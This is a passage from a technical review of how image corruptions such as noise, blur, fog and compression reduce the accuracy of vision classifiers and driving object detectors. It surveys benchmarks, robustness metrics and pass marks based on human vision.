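Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as simulated fog. This should have helped in fog if frequency were all that mattered, but accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs carry so much of their content in the low ones. Another possible reason is that fog also weakens the scene's contrast, which added noise does not imitate.

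Networks are not all sensitive to the same frequencies in an image. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that this sensitivity depends on the training images, the training method and the network's design.

### Searching for a network's weak frequencies

A fixed list of corruptions may not include the combination that harms a particular network most. *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions* (Machiraju, Herzog and Frossard, 2023) introduces MUFIA (Multiplicative Filter Attack), a program that searches for that combination.

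1. The program separates an image's brightness from its colour and leaves the colour unchanged.
2. It divides the brightness image into square blocks, 56 pixels wide for ImageNet photographs, and expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine.
3. It multiplies each pattern by a factor, using the same factors in every block. A factor of 1 leaves the pattern unchanged, a lower one weakens it, and a higher one strengthens it.
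4. Over 100 rounds, it adjusts the factors to push the network away from the correct class. A penalty keeps the altered image similar to the original.

The table shows the share of images that four networks classified correctly. AugMix is a training method that uses randomly altered copies of the training images. DeiT-B is a transformer, a newer design than a CNN. Card combines several networks after removing 95% of their connections.

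| Network and images | Clean | Standard corruptions | After MUFIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.7% | 39.5% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix, ImageNet | 77.3% | 49.3% | 0.4% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 81.4% | 67.6% | 6.7% |
| Card, CIFAR-10 | 96.6% | 92.8% | 38.7% |

The altered photographs mostly look a little blurred and somewhat darker or brighter, and the objects in them remain recognisable. Networks that had done well on the standard corruptions still failed on these photographs, so a good score on the standard corruptions is weak evidence of how a network will handle others.

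The results are weak evidence of how often such failures occur on the road. MUFIA uses access to the network to calculate a separate set of factors for each image, so its images are adversarial examples even when they resemble haze or a badly focused lens. On a standard measure of visual difference, its changes to the ImageNet photographs scored about 0.20 to 0.24, above the average of 0.13 for standard corruptions but well below the maximum of 0.45. Machiraju and colleagues show that harmful mixtures of blur and brightness exist, but weather and cameras may rarely produce them.

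### Texture and shape

Another explanation is that a network might recognise objects by different features than a person does. A person recognises a cat mainly by its outline, while a network might rely on the texture of its fur, which noise, blur or rain can destroy long before they hide the outline.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared how ten people and four CNNs sorted 1,280 images into 16 categories. The shape and texture in each image disagreed, as in a cat covered in elephant skin. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks at most 43% of the time.

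Networks seem to learn little about whole shapes because of the images they are trained on. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it could not recognise an outline. The correct class was still among its five highest-ranked classes for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for a full ResNet-50. If small patches are enough for most of the training task, a network can do well in training without learning whole shapes.

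Researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting so that texture was no longer a useful clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Training on both repainted and ordinary photographs strongly improved performance on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, including fog and motion blur but not brightness changes. The network trained only on repainted pictures was more vulnerable to strong blur than one trained on ordinary photographs, perhaps because it depended on the sharp edges in paintings.

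More recently, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues disputed the texture explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They argue that forcing a choice between two conflicting clues is misleading. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much worse people and networks performed. CNNs depended mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts. This dependence was much weaker with modern training methods and in newer designs such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers.

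According to both studies, the older networks rely heavily on small regions of the image. Blur can erase the outline of an ear or a wheel nut as easily as the texture of fur, so this reliance would help explain the failures whether the networks use local shape or texture. The evidence that networks rely specifically on texture is now weaker than it appeared in 2018.

### Random noise and deliberate attacks

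*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples, although they need an attacker, have the same origin as errors on noisy images.

Their argument treats an image as a point in space, with one dimension for every number in the file. A CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels square with three colours, has 3,072 dimensions. Random noise moves the point a certain distance in a random direction. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the images that the network gets right from those it gets wrong. The share of noisy copies that land on the wrong side then determines the distance to the boundary:

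*d* = −*σ*·Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

- *d* is the distance from the clean image to the nearest error.
- *σ* is now the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension.
- *μ* is now the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong.
- Φ⁻¹ converts this share to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 1%, it is −2.33.

If *σ* is 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, away. An attacker who knows the shortest route to the boundary can therefore fool the network with a change less than a twentieth the size of the noise. Random noise is spread over all 3,072 dimensions, so very little of it points towards the boundary.

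Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several classifiers and found that it held approximately for most images. In one case, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and an attack program found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the program found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The formula gives the right general scale but can be far off for a single image.

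The link is also much weaker for fog than for noise. Adversarial training, or training on attacked images, helped the researchers' CIFAR-10 network handle noise and blur. But it lowered the network's accuracy in fog, and on images with the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. The formula assumes noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, whereas fog changes large areas together.

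Training on noise gave similarly narrow protection. An ImageNet network trained this way correctly classified 57% of images with the heaviest noise. When such images were also JPEG-compressed, its accuracy fell to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference. Cameras often compress their pictures, so a network may need to handle noise and compression together.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarial errors on an artificial classification task where the true boundary between the classes was known. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary test errors were mostly close to that boundary, where people also find the choice hard. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Allowing only adversarial images that could have come from the task itself eliminated 90% of adversarial errors.

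Natural corruptions and attacks affect a network through some of the same weaknesses, but protection against one does not guarantee protection against the other. A manufacturer that makes its detector more resistant to attacks still has to test it in fog, where the change could even make the detector perform worse.

### How people and networks compare

In the 2010s, people were clearly better than networks at recognising objects in corrupted images. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2023) summarises two experiments that showed this. Dodge and Karam (2017) found that people coped better with noise and blur even after the networks had extra training on both. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found that networks' accuracy fell faster than people's as many kinds of distortion grew stronger.

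The texture study also compared people with networks. People saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. An ordinary ResNet-50 handled most distortions poorly, while the one trained on repainted photographs came close to human accuracy on many of them. Geirhos and colleagues attribute much of people's robustness to their use of shape, which stays fairly stable when rain or noise disturbs an object's surface.

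Large vision models have since closed much of this gap, at least for classification. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared 19 people with 58 vision models on six artificial distortions. One rebuilt the photograph from small pictures of similar colour, another covered it with stickers, and a third made neighbouring squares alternately lighter and darker. Each participant had 2.5 seconds to view an image and another 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. The best models matched or outperformed the best people, but other models did much worse. The test was also difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose AI models that newer versions have since replaced.

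The test used such strange distortions because modern training collections, gathered from the web, already contain many blurred, noisy and compressed photographs. A model trained on them can score well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen similar damage. The artificial distortions give better evidence that the best models can cope with unfamiliar damage, but they do not measure performance in fog or motion blur. The models also had only to identify what an image showed, without having to find a distant pedestrian or meet a deadline. A detector on a car's computer is usually much smaller than the largest vision models and may not be as robust.

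## How corruptions are classified and their severity measured

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Most benchmarks for natural corruptions follow the design of ImageNet-C, the dataset on which ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 39.2%. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made this dataset by running ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through 15 programs that each imitate one kind of damage. They sort the programs into four categories.

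- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, from the irregular arrival of photons; and impulse noise, stray coloured pixels such as bit errors produce.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion, and zoom blur, which occurs when the camera moves quickly towards an object.
- **Weather:** snow, frost on a lens or window, fog, and changes of brightness.
- **Digital:** changes of contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

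Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, so each photograph exists in 75 corrupted versions. Networks should not be trained on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well they handle corruptions that were not in their training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning. Haque and colleagues used all 19, which gives 95 versions of each photograph.

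Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a network's average accuracy across the corruptions it may encounter, whereas adversarial robustness is its worst-case performance under small changes an attacker can make.

To score a classifier, they compare its errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For one corruption *c*, the corruption error is

CE(*c*) = Σ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σ *A*(*s*, *c*)

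- *E*(*s*, *c*) is the share of images that the network gets wrong at severity level *s*.
- *A*(*s*, *c*) is the same share for AlexNet.
- Both sums run over the five levels.

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions of a model's error divided by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. It is usually given as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The division keeps a hard corruption such as fog from counting for more than an easy one such as a change of brightness.

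ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, which means that it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. Its actual error rate on those images is about 61%. Its corruption error is 57 for brightness, 66 for fog, 78 for motion blur and 89 for frosted glass, so the three years of progress between AlexNet and ResNet-50 helped much more with some corruptions than with others.

A network can also have a lower mCE simply because it is more accurate overall. Suppose network A misclassifies 40% of clean images and 60% of corrupted ones, while network B misclassifies 20% and 55%. B has the lower mCE, but corruption raises its error rate by 35 percentage points and A's by only 20. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. By this measure, they found almost no improvement between AlexNet and the ResNets. The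 newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

### Scores for object detectors

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions at five severity levels to three image collections with labelled boxes: PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. They measured detection performance with two scores.

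mPC = (1/75)·Σ *P*(*c*, *s*)

rPC = mPC / *P*(clean)

*P* is the detector's average precision, and the sum covers all 75 combinations of corruption and level. The mean performance under corruption (mPC) is therefore an ordinary average, and the relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that remains. The table shows four of their results on COCO.

| Detector | Clean mAP | mPC | rPC |
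|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN with a large ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |

Both versions of Faster R-CNN lose about 18 points. The second has the better rPC only because it starts from a higher score, so rPC should always appear next to the clean mAP. Cascade R-CNN improves the final layers, which place and label the boxes, and gains four points on clean images but only two on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that better final layers cannot recover information the early layers have lost. This fits the pedestrian's coat example, where the network set the weakened edge to zero long before it scored the box.

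Averaging scores across corruptions can hide a failure in one of them. A detector with a clean mAP of 40 that scores 36 under one corruption and 12 under another has an mPC of 24 and an rPC of 60%. A second detector with the same clean mAP that scores 24 under both has the same mPC and rPC. A car with the first detector can drive almost normally in one condition but should not drive at all in the other, while the second detector is mediocre in both.

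Averaging over severity levels hides failures in the same way. Scores of 38, 36, 30, 12 and 4 at the five levels also average 24, although the detector works well up to level 3 and hardly at all beyond it. An engineer needs the separate score for every corruption and level to find this drop.

### The Fraunhofer taxonomy

ImageNet-C groups some corruptions by cause, such as weather, and others by appearance, such as blur. Fog and loss of contrast therefore fall into different categories, even though fog reduces contrast. Becker and colleagues at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, instead describe each corruption by both its source and its main visual effect.

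One classification of corruptions uses four sources along the path from the scene to the network: the environment, the sensor and its optics, image processing, and data transfer through the system. Combining these with eleven visual effects gives 44 possible pairs, which are reduced to twelve groups.

| Group | Usual source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| G1 Noise | Sensor and optics | Photon noise, defective pixels |
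| G2 Blur | Sensor and optics | Defocus, motion blur, zoom blur |
| G3 Resolution | Image processing | Pixelation, rescaling |
| G4 Compression | Image processing | JPEG blocks, bands in smooth areas |
| G5 Colour | Image processing | Wrong white balance, changed saturation |
| G6 Brightness and exposure | Image processing | Gamma errors, dark corners |
| G7 Geometry | Image processing | Stretching, rotation, tilt |
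| G8 Weather | Environment | Fog, snow, frost, spatter |
| G9 Obstruction | Environment | Dirt or droplets on the lens |
| G10 Sharpness and contrast | Image processing | Excessive sharpening, low contrast |
| G11 System faults | Transfer | Memory errors, a damaged cable |
| G12 Change over time | Any | Flicker, repeated or missing frames |

Eleven groups correspond to one visual effect each. The exception is G11, which Becker and colleagues define by its source alone.

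The table lists only the usual source of each corruption. An image can become too bright because the sun comes out or because the software misjudges the exposure, and Becker and colleagues label artificial brightening with both sources. They treat such labels as a convention for borderline cases.

The groups are also too broad to replace the names of individual corruptions. For example, defocus blur and motion blur share a group and a source, but a detector may handle one and not the other.

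The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist. None of the 19 corruptions in the extended ImageNet-C set belongs to G9, G11 or G12, so a detector can achieve an excellent rPC without being tested on a dirty lens, a damaged cable or a missing frame.

### Why one level 3 differs from another

A severity level is a setting in a particular program, such as the width of a blur or the strength of added noise. Level 3 of one corruption may not damage an image as much as level 3 of another. Becker and colleagues therefore kept the existing levels and measured how much each level changes a clean COCO photograph, using three standard image-quality metrics.

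- **Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR)** compares the two images pixel by pixel. It is 10·log₁₀(255²/MSE) for an 8-bit image, where MSE is the average squared difference. If every pixel is off by 25 levels, the PSNR is 20.2 decibels. Lower values mean more damage, and a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error.
- **Structural similarity (SSIM)** compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. Identical images score 1, so Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, which rises with the damage.
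- **Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS)** passes both images through a neural network and compares its internal values, weighted to match human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0.

The table shows their measurements for level 3 of six ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Corruption at level 3 | PSNR (dB) | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.012 | 0.286 |
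| Defocus blur | 22.2 | 0.017 | 0.428 |
| Motion blur | 20.2 | 0.038 | 0.364 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.027 | 0.513 |
| Low contrast | 14.4 | 0.148 | 0.339 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.193 | 0.311 |

Fog does about ten times as much damage as defocus when measured by PSNR, but less when measured by LPIPS. This is probably because fog shifts the brightness of nearly every pixel while leaving many edges in place, whereas defocus removes the edges but keeps the overall brightness. No single measure can therefore put all corruptions on one scale of severity.

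The steps between levels are uneven too. Each level of Gaussian noise lowers the PSNR by about 3 dB, but fog lowers it by only 2.2 dB in total between levels 1 and 5, and its mildest setting is already severe. Level 2 elastic distortion does far more damage than level 3 on all three measures.

Severity levels can differ just as much between two programs with the same name. Becker and colleagues compared ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur with one from research on image quality, whose levels follow how people perceive the damage. Level 1 in ImageNet-C has a PSNR of 27.5 dB and an LPIPS of 0.171. The other program leaves the image unchanged at level 1 and reaches almost the same values, 27.4 dB and 0.161, only at level 3.

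At level 5, the two blurs have similar PSNR (20.8 and 21.3 dB) and LPIPS (0.544 and 0.491), but their 1 − SSIM values are 0.032 and 0.393. The researchers probably used different settings for the two sets, so the SSIM values are not comparable between them.

### What COCO-Degradation found

Becker and colleagues used the taxonomy and the measurements to build COCO-Degradation. It combines 19 corruptions from the ImageNet-C family, 24 distortions from image-quality research and 16 imitations of real camera and system failures. Applying each at five levels to 5,000 COCO photographs gives nearly 1.5 million images. The main test used the detector YOLOv10-m, and further tests used YOLOv9-m, YOLO11-m and the transformer RT-DETR-l.

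At the same nominal level, the ImageNet-C corruptions generally lowered YOLOv10-m's mAP more than the image-quality distortions did. Becker and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet-C's corruptions being designed as stress tests, whereas the image-quality distortions cover the range of damage people notice, and many of them leave the objects intact.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the detector was tested on weaker noise. At its strongest, the white noise in the image-quality set has a PSNR of 20.5 dB, which is between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise.

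The camera and system failures behaved differently from the other two families, and in some of them image quality fell abruptly. A damaged cable changes the picture little at level 1 (PSNR 32.9 dB) but ruins much of it at level 5 (12.9 dB).

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested the same four kinds of detector on COCO photographs with mixed corruptions. The mAP of all four fell steadily as severity increased, and the ImageNet-C corruptions again lowered it more than the image-quality distortions did. Switching from a YOLO detector to a transformer evidently does not prevent this loss.

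Some of the measured settings should also be left out of any average. Four of the 24 image-quality distortions left the photographs unchanged at every level, by all three measures. A detector would keep its full score on these images and appear more robust than it is. Another distortion, a change of contrast, has a PSNR of 0.9 dB at level 2, 37.4 dB at level 3 and 0.9 dB at level 4, which looks more like a software fault than an intended change in severity.

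Elastic distortion bends the picture but leaves the reference boxes where they were, so a detector can lose points for drawing a box in the right place.

The name of a benchmark may be ambiguous. For example, Becker and colleagues list four versions of COCO-C. Michaelis and colleagues apply every corruption at every level to every photograph, while a 2023 version applies only one corruption at one level to each photograph. The other two use different corruptions. rPC scores from different versions are therefore not comparable.

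### Pass marks based on human vision

All these scores compare detectors with one another or with their own performance on clean images, but none defines what performance is good enough. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes a pass mark based on human performance, under which an alteration that does not impair human recognition should not impair the network's either.

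They turn this into a test in four steps.

1. They express the strength of an alteration as a visual change Δ*v* between 0 and 1. It is 1 minus the visual information fidelity, a measure of how much of the original's visual information survives. If people cannot see the alteration, or if it improves the picture, Δ*v* is 0. This avoids a weakness of fixed settings, since the same brightening can make a dark photograph easier to read and a bright one harder.
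2. They show people original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and ask whether the picture contains a car.
3. They sort the answers by Δ*v* and find the point at which human accuracy falls significantly below its level on the originals.
4. Up to that point, the network must be at least as accurate on altered photographs as on the originals.

A second version of the test requires the network to give the same answer before and after the alteration, so engineers can also use it on unlabelled images.

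Hu and colleagues chose their alterations from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 hazards for computer vision, after narrowing it to the 954 that a change to a single image can represent. They tested eight alterations on about 2,000 participants, who gave about 80,000 answers. On ImageNet photographs, people's accuracy held steady until the visual change passed 0.98 for defocus, 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.87 for brightness, 0.84 for frost and 0.77 for contrast. ImageNet-C's noise, defocus and frost stay below these limits, but its brightness changes exceed them.

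None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. For ImageNet networks, this result partly reflects uncertainty in the measurements. ResNet-50 correctly recognised 99.53% of the original images and 99.08% of the noisy versions. The gap was 0.45 percentage points, with a margin of uncertainty of about one point, so the network would have needed more than 100% accuracy on the noisy images to pass.

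The results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, are stronger evidence. One network lost eight points within the range of contrast changes that people tolerate. It ranked first of seven on the standard benchmark for JPEG compression, but fifth when the test covered the range of compression that people tolerate.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the method to 14 corruptions, 16 object categories and 7,718 participants. Instead of five fixed levels, they covered the whole range from an intact image to one with no visual information left. They plot accuracy against Δ*v* for people and for the network, and calculate

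HMRI = 1 − *A*(h>m) / *A*(h)

The human-relative robustness index is 1 − *A*(h>m)/*A*(h), where *A*(h) is the area under the human accuracy curve and *A*(h>m) is the area by which that curve lies above the network's. If people average 80% accuracy and the network's shortfall averages 10 points, the index is 1 − 0.10/0.80, or 0.875. A score of 1 means the network is at least as accurate as people at every corruption strength. A separate index covers the ranges in which the network is better, so better performance in light noise cannot offset worse performance in heavy noise.

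No network in the study matched people in both accuracy and consistency over the whole range, not even one that led the ImageNet-C ranking at the time. In the later LAION-C experiment, which used other distortions and newer models, the best models equalled the best people. How networks compare with people therefore depends on the corruption and on the year.

It also depends on the task. Both studies by this group, like LAION-C, tested only recognizing what a photograph contained, not finding a distant pedestrian in it. Hu and colleagues expect their method to work for object detectors too, but did not test it on any.

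Railways have gone further towards making human performance a legal reference. According to Tagiew and Balaji (*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, 2025), EU Regulation 402/2013 allows a company to show that a new system is safe by comparing it with a similar one already in use, which can be a human driver. They collect field measurements of how far away people notice an object on the track. For a 0.4 m² rectangle with 30% contrast, the median distance is more than 750 m by day and 60 m at night. With 8% contrast, it is 240 m by day.

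The study's own data consist of 711 reactions by 43 train drivers in simulators. The data include how quickly drivers noticed obstacles but not how many they missed, so they can support a requirement for detection speed but not yet one for reliability.

A human standard can also be too low. According to accident statistics cited by Tagiew and Balaji, train drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% across all conditions. A vision system that only matched them would still fail to prevent most collisions.

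### Pass marks in physical units

A pass mark can also state the conditions in units that someone can measure on site. Foggy Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with simulated fog that Michaelis and colleagues used alongside their own benchmark, defines its three levels by attenuation coefficients that correspond to visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m. An operator can check from a weather report whether visibility is above 150 m, which isn't possible with a label such as "level 3".

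Stating the visibility also lets an engineer work out what the detector has to see. Suppose a car needs 0.35 seconds from image capture to finished plan, the limit in Saito and colleagues' production computer, and then brakes at 6 m/s².

| | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 5 m | 10 m |
| Braking distance | 16 m | 64 m |
| Total | 21 m | 74 m |
| Contrast left at that distance, visibility 150 m | 66% | 23% |

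At 50 km/h, the detector has to find a pedestrian who keeps two thirds of her contrast, but at 100 km/h in the same fog, she is more than three times as far away and keeps less than a quarter. A requirement could therefore state that the detector must find a given share of pedestrians up to 74 m away whenever visibility is at least 150 m, and that the car must slow down when visibility is lower. The acceptable share has to be decided separately, and human performance is one possible guide.

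Blur can be measured by the length of a streak in pixels, and darkness by the light on the road in lux. The severity of glare and dirt is harder to specify because their effect depends on where in the image they fall.

There are too many possible faults to write a separate requirement for each. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) suggests starting from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the manufacturer allows the machine to work. Experts on the application, the sensor and safety then list what can degrade the camera image within that domain, and check whether the requirements cover the resulting situations. This is a position paper, so the approach still has to be shown to work on a real system.

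### Frequency, combinations and time

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness in terms of how often each corruption occurs in the real world. Their benchmark has no data on these frequencies and weights all 15 corruptions equally, as do mPC and rPC. Hu and colleagues likewise sample the settings of each alteration uniformly, and point out that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics.

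Weighting by frequency would make the average more realistic but could hide failures even more. If the detector from the earlier example spends 99% of its time in the corruption where it scores 36 and 1% in the one where it scores 12, its rPC rises from 60% to 89%, although it still fails in the rare condition. An estimate of risk needs separate figures for how often the condition occurs and how many objects the detector then misses.

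The standard benchmarks also apply one corruption at a time, whereas a wet night combines darkness, noise, glare and drops on the windscreen. A network that scores well on single corruptions may still do badly on a combination. In Ford and colleagues' study, for example, the network trained with noise lost most of its accuracy on noisy images when they were also JPEG-compressed.

Testing all combinations of corruptions is hardly practical. ImageNet-C has 75 conditions when its corruptions are applied one at a time, but pairs alone give 5,250 across all severity levels and both orders. The order matters because blur smooths noise already in the image but not noise added afterward. Becker and colleagues describe how to test corruptions applied in sequence, but their main results cover only single corruptions.

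*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a case where several extreme conditions coincided and a tree blocked part of the view. As the distance to the object shrank, the average confidence of a group of networks rose and fell erratically, and the networks' individual scores differed widely until the object was very close. This single case was picked to show a severe failure, but it shows a kind of failure that a score for separate photographs cannot capture.

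Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second collection, ImageNet-P, to test how networks handle change over time. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames that change slightly from one to the next, for example by growing brighter or tilting. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the network's prediction changes. Networks can rank differently on this measure than on ImageNet-C, so a network with steadier predictions is not necessarily more accurate.

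A detector can also be steady but unsafe. One that never found a pedestrian would have a flip probability of zero, the best possible score. Suppose one detector finds a pedestrian in every second frame of a 30-frame sequence, and another finds her in the first 15 frames and then loses her. Both miss her in half the frames. The first changes its answer at all 29 steps, but a tracker can bridge gaps of one frame. The second changes its answer only once, but leaves the car unable to detect her for half a second.

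Becker and colleagues name twelve kinds of temporal fault for group G12, including flicker, continual autofocus searching, and missing or repeated frames, but their experiments test detectors only on single images. For braking decisions, it would be useful to also measure the longest run of frames in which the detector misses an object, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres for each second that a pedestrian goes undetected.

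## Measured losses in road-vehicle perception

### Early tests on people and street scenes

In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) tested several leading person detectors on images with simulated corruptions. They simulated haze and defocus using distances from a stereo camera, so distant objects faded or blurred by the right amount.

One of their measures is the number of false alarms that result from lowering the detection threshold far enough to find a person again. On the worst-affected images, moderate blur or haze raised the number of false alarms per image by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 for the MS-CNN detector. At that rate, a detector that had raised one false alarm in 10,000 images would raise between one in ten images and ten in every image. These are extreme cases, so they don't show how often detections fail this badly. Some of the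 changes that caused such failures were barely visible to people.

A year later, Michaelis and colleagues measured average losses by training the same detector, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, separately on three datasets and testing each copy on the 15 standard corruptions.

| Collection | Clean score | Average score under corruption | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
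| COCO (everyday photographs) | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

PASCAL VOC has a more lenient scoring rule, so only the last column is comparable across datasets. The detector lost the most performance on street scenes, which contain many small objects.

Michaelis and colleagues also tested the Cityscapes detector in the depth-based fog of Foggy Cityscapes. Its score fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2 at a visibility of 600 m, 25.1 at 300 m and 18.7 at 150 m, which is 51% of the clear-air score.

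The 17% loss at 600 m visibility is surprising, because a car 50 m away keeps 78% of its contrast in such thin fog. Distant objects probably account for much of the loss. A car 200 m away keeps only 37% of its contrast and is also very small in the image.

### How several cameras become one map

A planner needs the positions of objects around the car in metres, which a box in a single photograph does not show. Many newer systems therefore use bird's-eye-view (BEV) perception, which combines the images from all cameras into one map of the surroundings, seen from above.

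1. A neural network turns each camera image into a feature map, as in an ordinary detector.
2. For each position in the feature map, the network estimates how far away the visible surface is.
3. The software knows where each camera sits and which way it points, so it can work out where that surface lies relative to the car. It places the feature in the matching cell of a ground grid.
4. Features from different cameras that fall in the same cell are added together, and the last layers find objects in the finished grid.

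A wrong distance estimate puts an object in the wrong place. If a cyclist is 20 m away, 30 degrees to the left, the network should place her features 10 m to the left and 17 m ahead. If it estimates 30 m in poor light, it places them 15 m to the left and 26 m ahead.

Other designs work in the opposite direction: they start with possible object positions around the car, calculate where each would appear in the camera images, and collect the features there. They do not need a separate distance estimate for every part of the image.

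### What corruption costs a bird's-eye-view detector

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 camera-only networks. Its benchmark, RoboBEV, takes driving scenes from nuScenes, filmed with six cameras around the car, and applies eight corruptions at three severity levels to produce 866,736 images.

The table shows the share of the clean score that five of the detectors kept, averaged over the three levels. The score is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1. Half of it is mAP, and the other half rates how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, direction, speed and state of the objects it finds.

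| Detector | Clean NDS | Brightness | Fog | Motion blur | Darkness | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.42 | 95% | 93% | 63% | 66% | 45% |
| BEVFormer (base) | 0.52 | 81% | 79% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| BEVDepth | 0.41 | 71% | 72% | 62% | 43% | 21% |
| BEVerse (tiny version) | 0.47 | 57% | 60% | 57% | 13% | 14% |
| SOLOFusion | 0.54 | 80% | 83% | 68% | 49% | 26% |

Xie and colleagues report separate results for each corruption across 22 detectors. Snow reduced performance the most for 17 of them. Motion blur reduced it more than either fog or brightness for 21, and fog reduced it slightly more than brightness for 16.

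A model that scored well on clean images could still score poorly in the dark. BEVerse beat DETR3D on clean images, but in simulated darkness it scored 0.06, compared with 0.28 for DETR3D.

Xie and colleagues conclude that detectors are more robust if they do not estimate distances for the whole image. Snow and darkness caused the largest distance errors and the largest drops in score in BEVDepth, which does estimate these distances. However, most of the distance-estimating networks also processed smaller images, typically 704 by 256 pixels instead of 1,600 by 900, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of distance estimation.

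NDS also understates how many objects a detector misses, because half of the score is calculated only from objects the detector has found. In another test, a network trained with cameras and lidar lost most of its lidar data and kept 47% of its NDS but only 12% of its mAP. The percentages in the table may therefore overstate the detectors' ability to find objects.

Corruption also made the detectors worse at estimating speed, even with mild changes in lighting. A planner may then have a cyclist's correct position but miscalculate when she will reach the junction.

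These losses apply to cars that rely on cameras alone. With cameras and a working lidar, the network BEVFusion scored 0.71 on clean images and 0.68 in simulated darkness. A lidar-only version scored 0.69, so the cameras slightly lowered the score in darkness.

### Vision-language models that answer without looking

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and answers in text. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with RoboBEV, tested twelve such models. In its benchmark, DriveBench, the models answer questions about nuScenes scenes, such as which way a certain car is moving, with clean images and under 15 corruptions.

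Image corruption appeared to have little effect on the models' scores. GPT-4o scored 35.4 out of 100 on perception questions with clean images and 35.3 with corrupted ones. A second language model awarded points for correct answers and good explanations.

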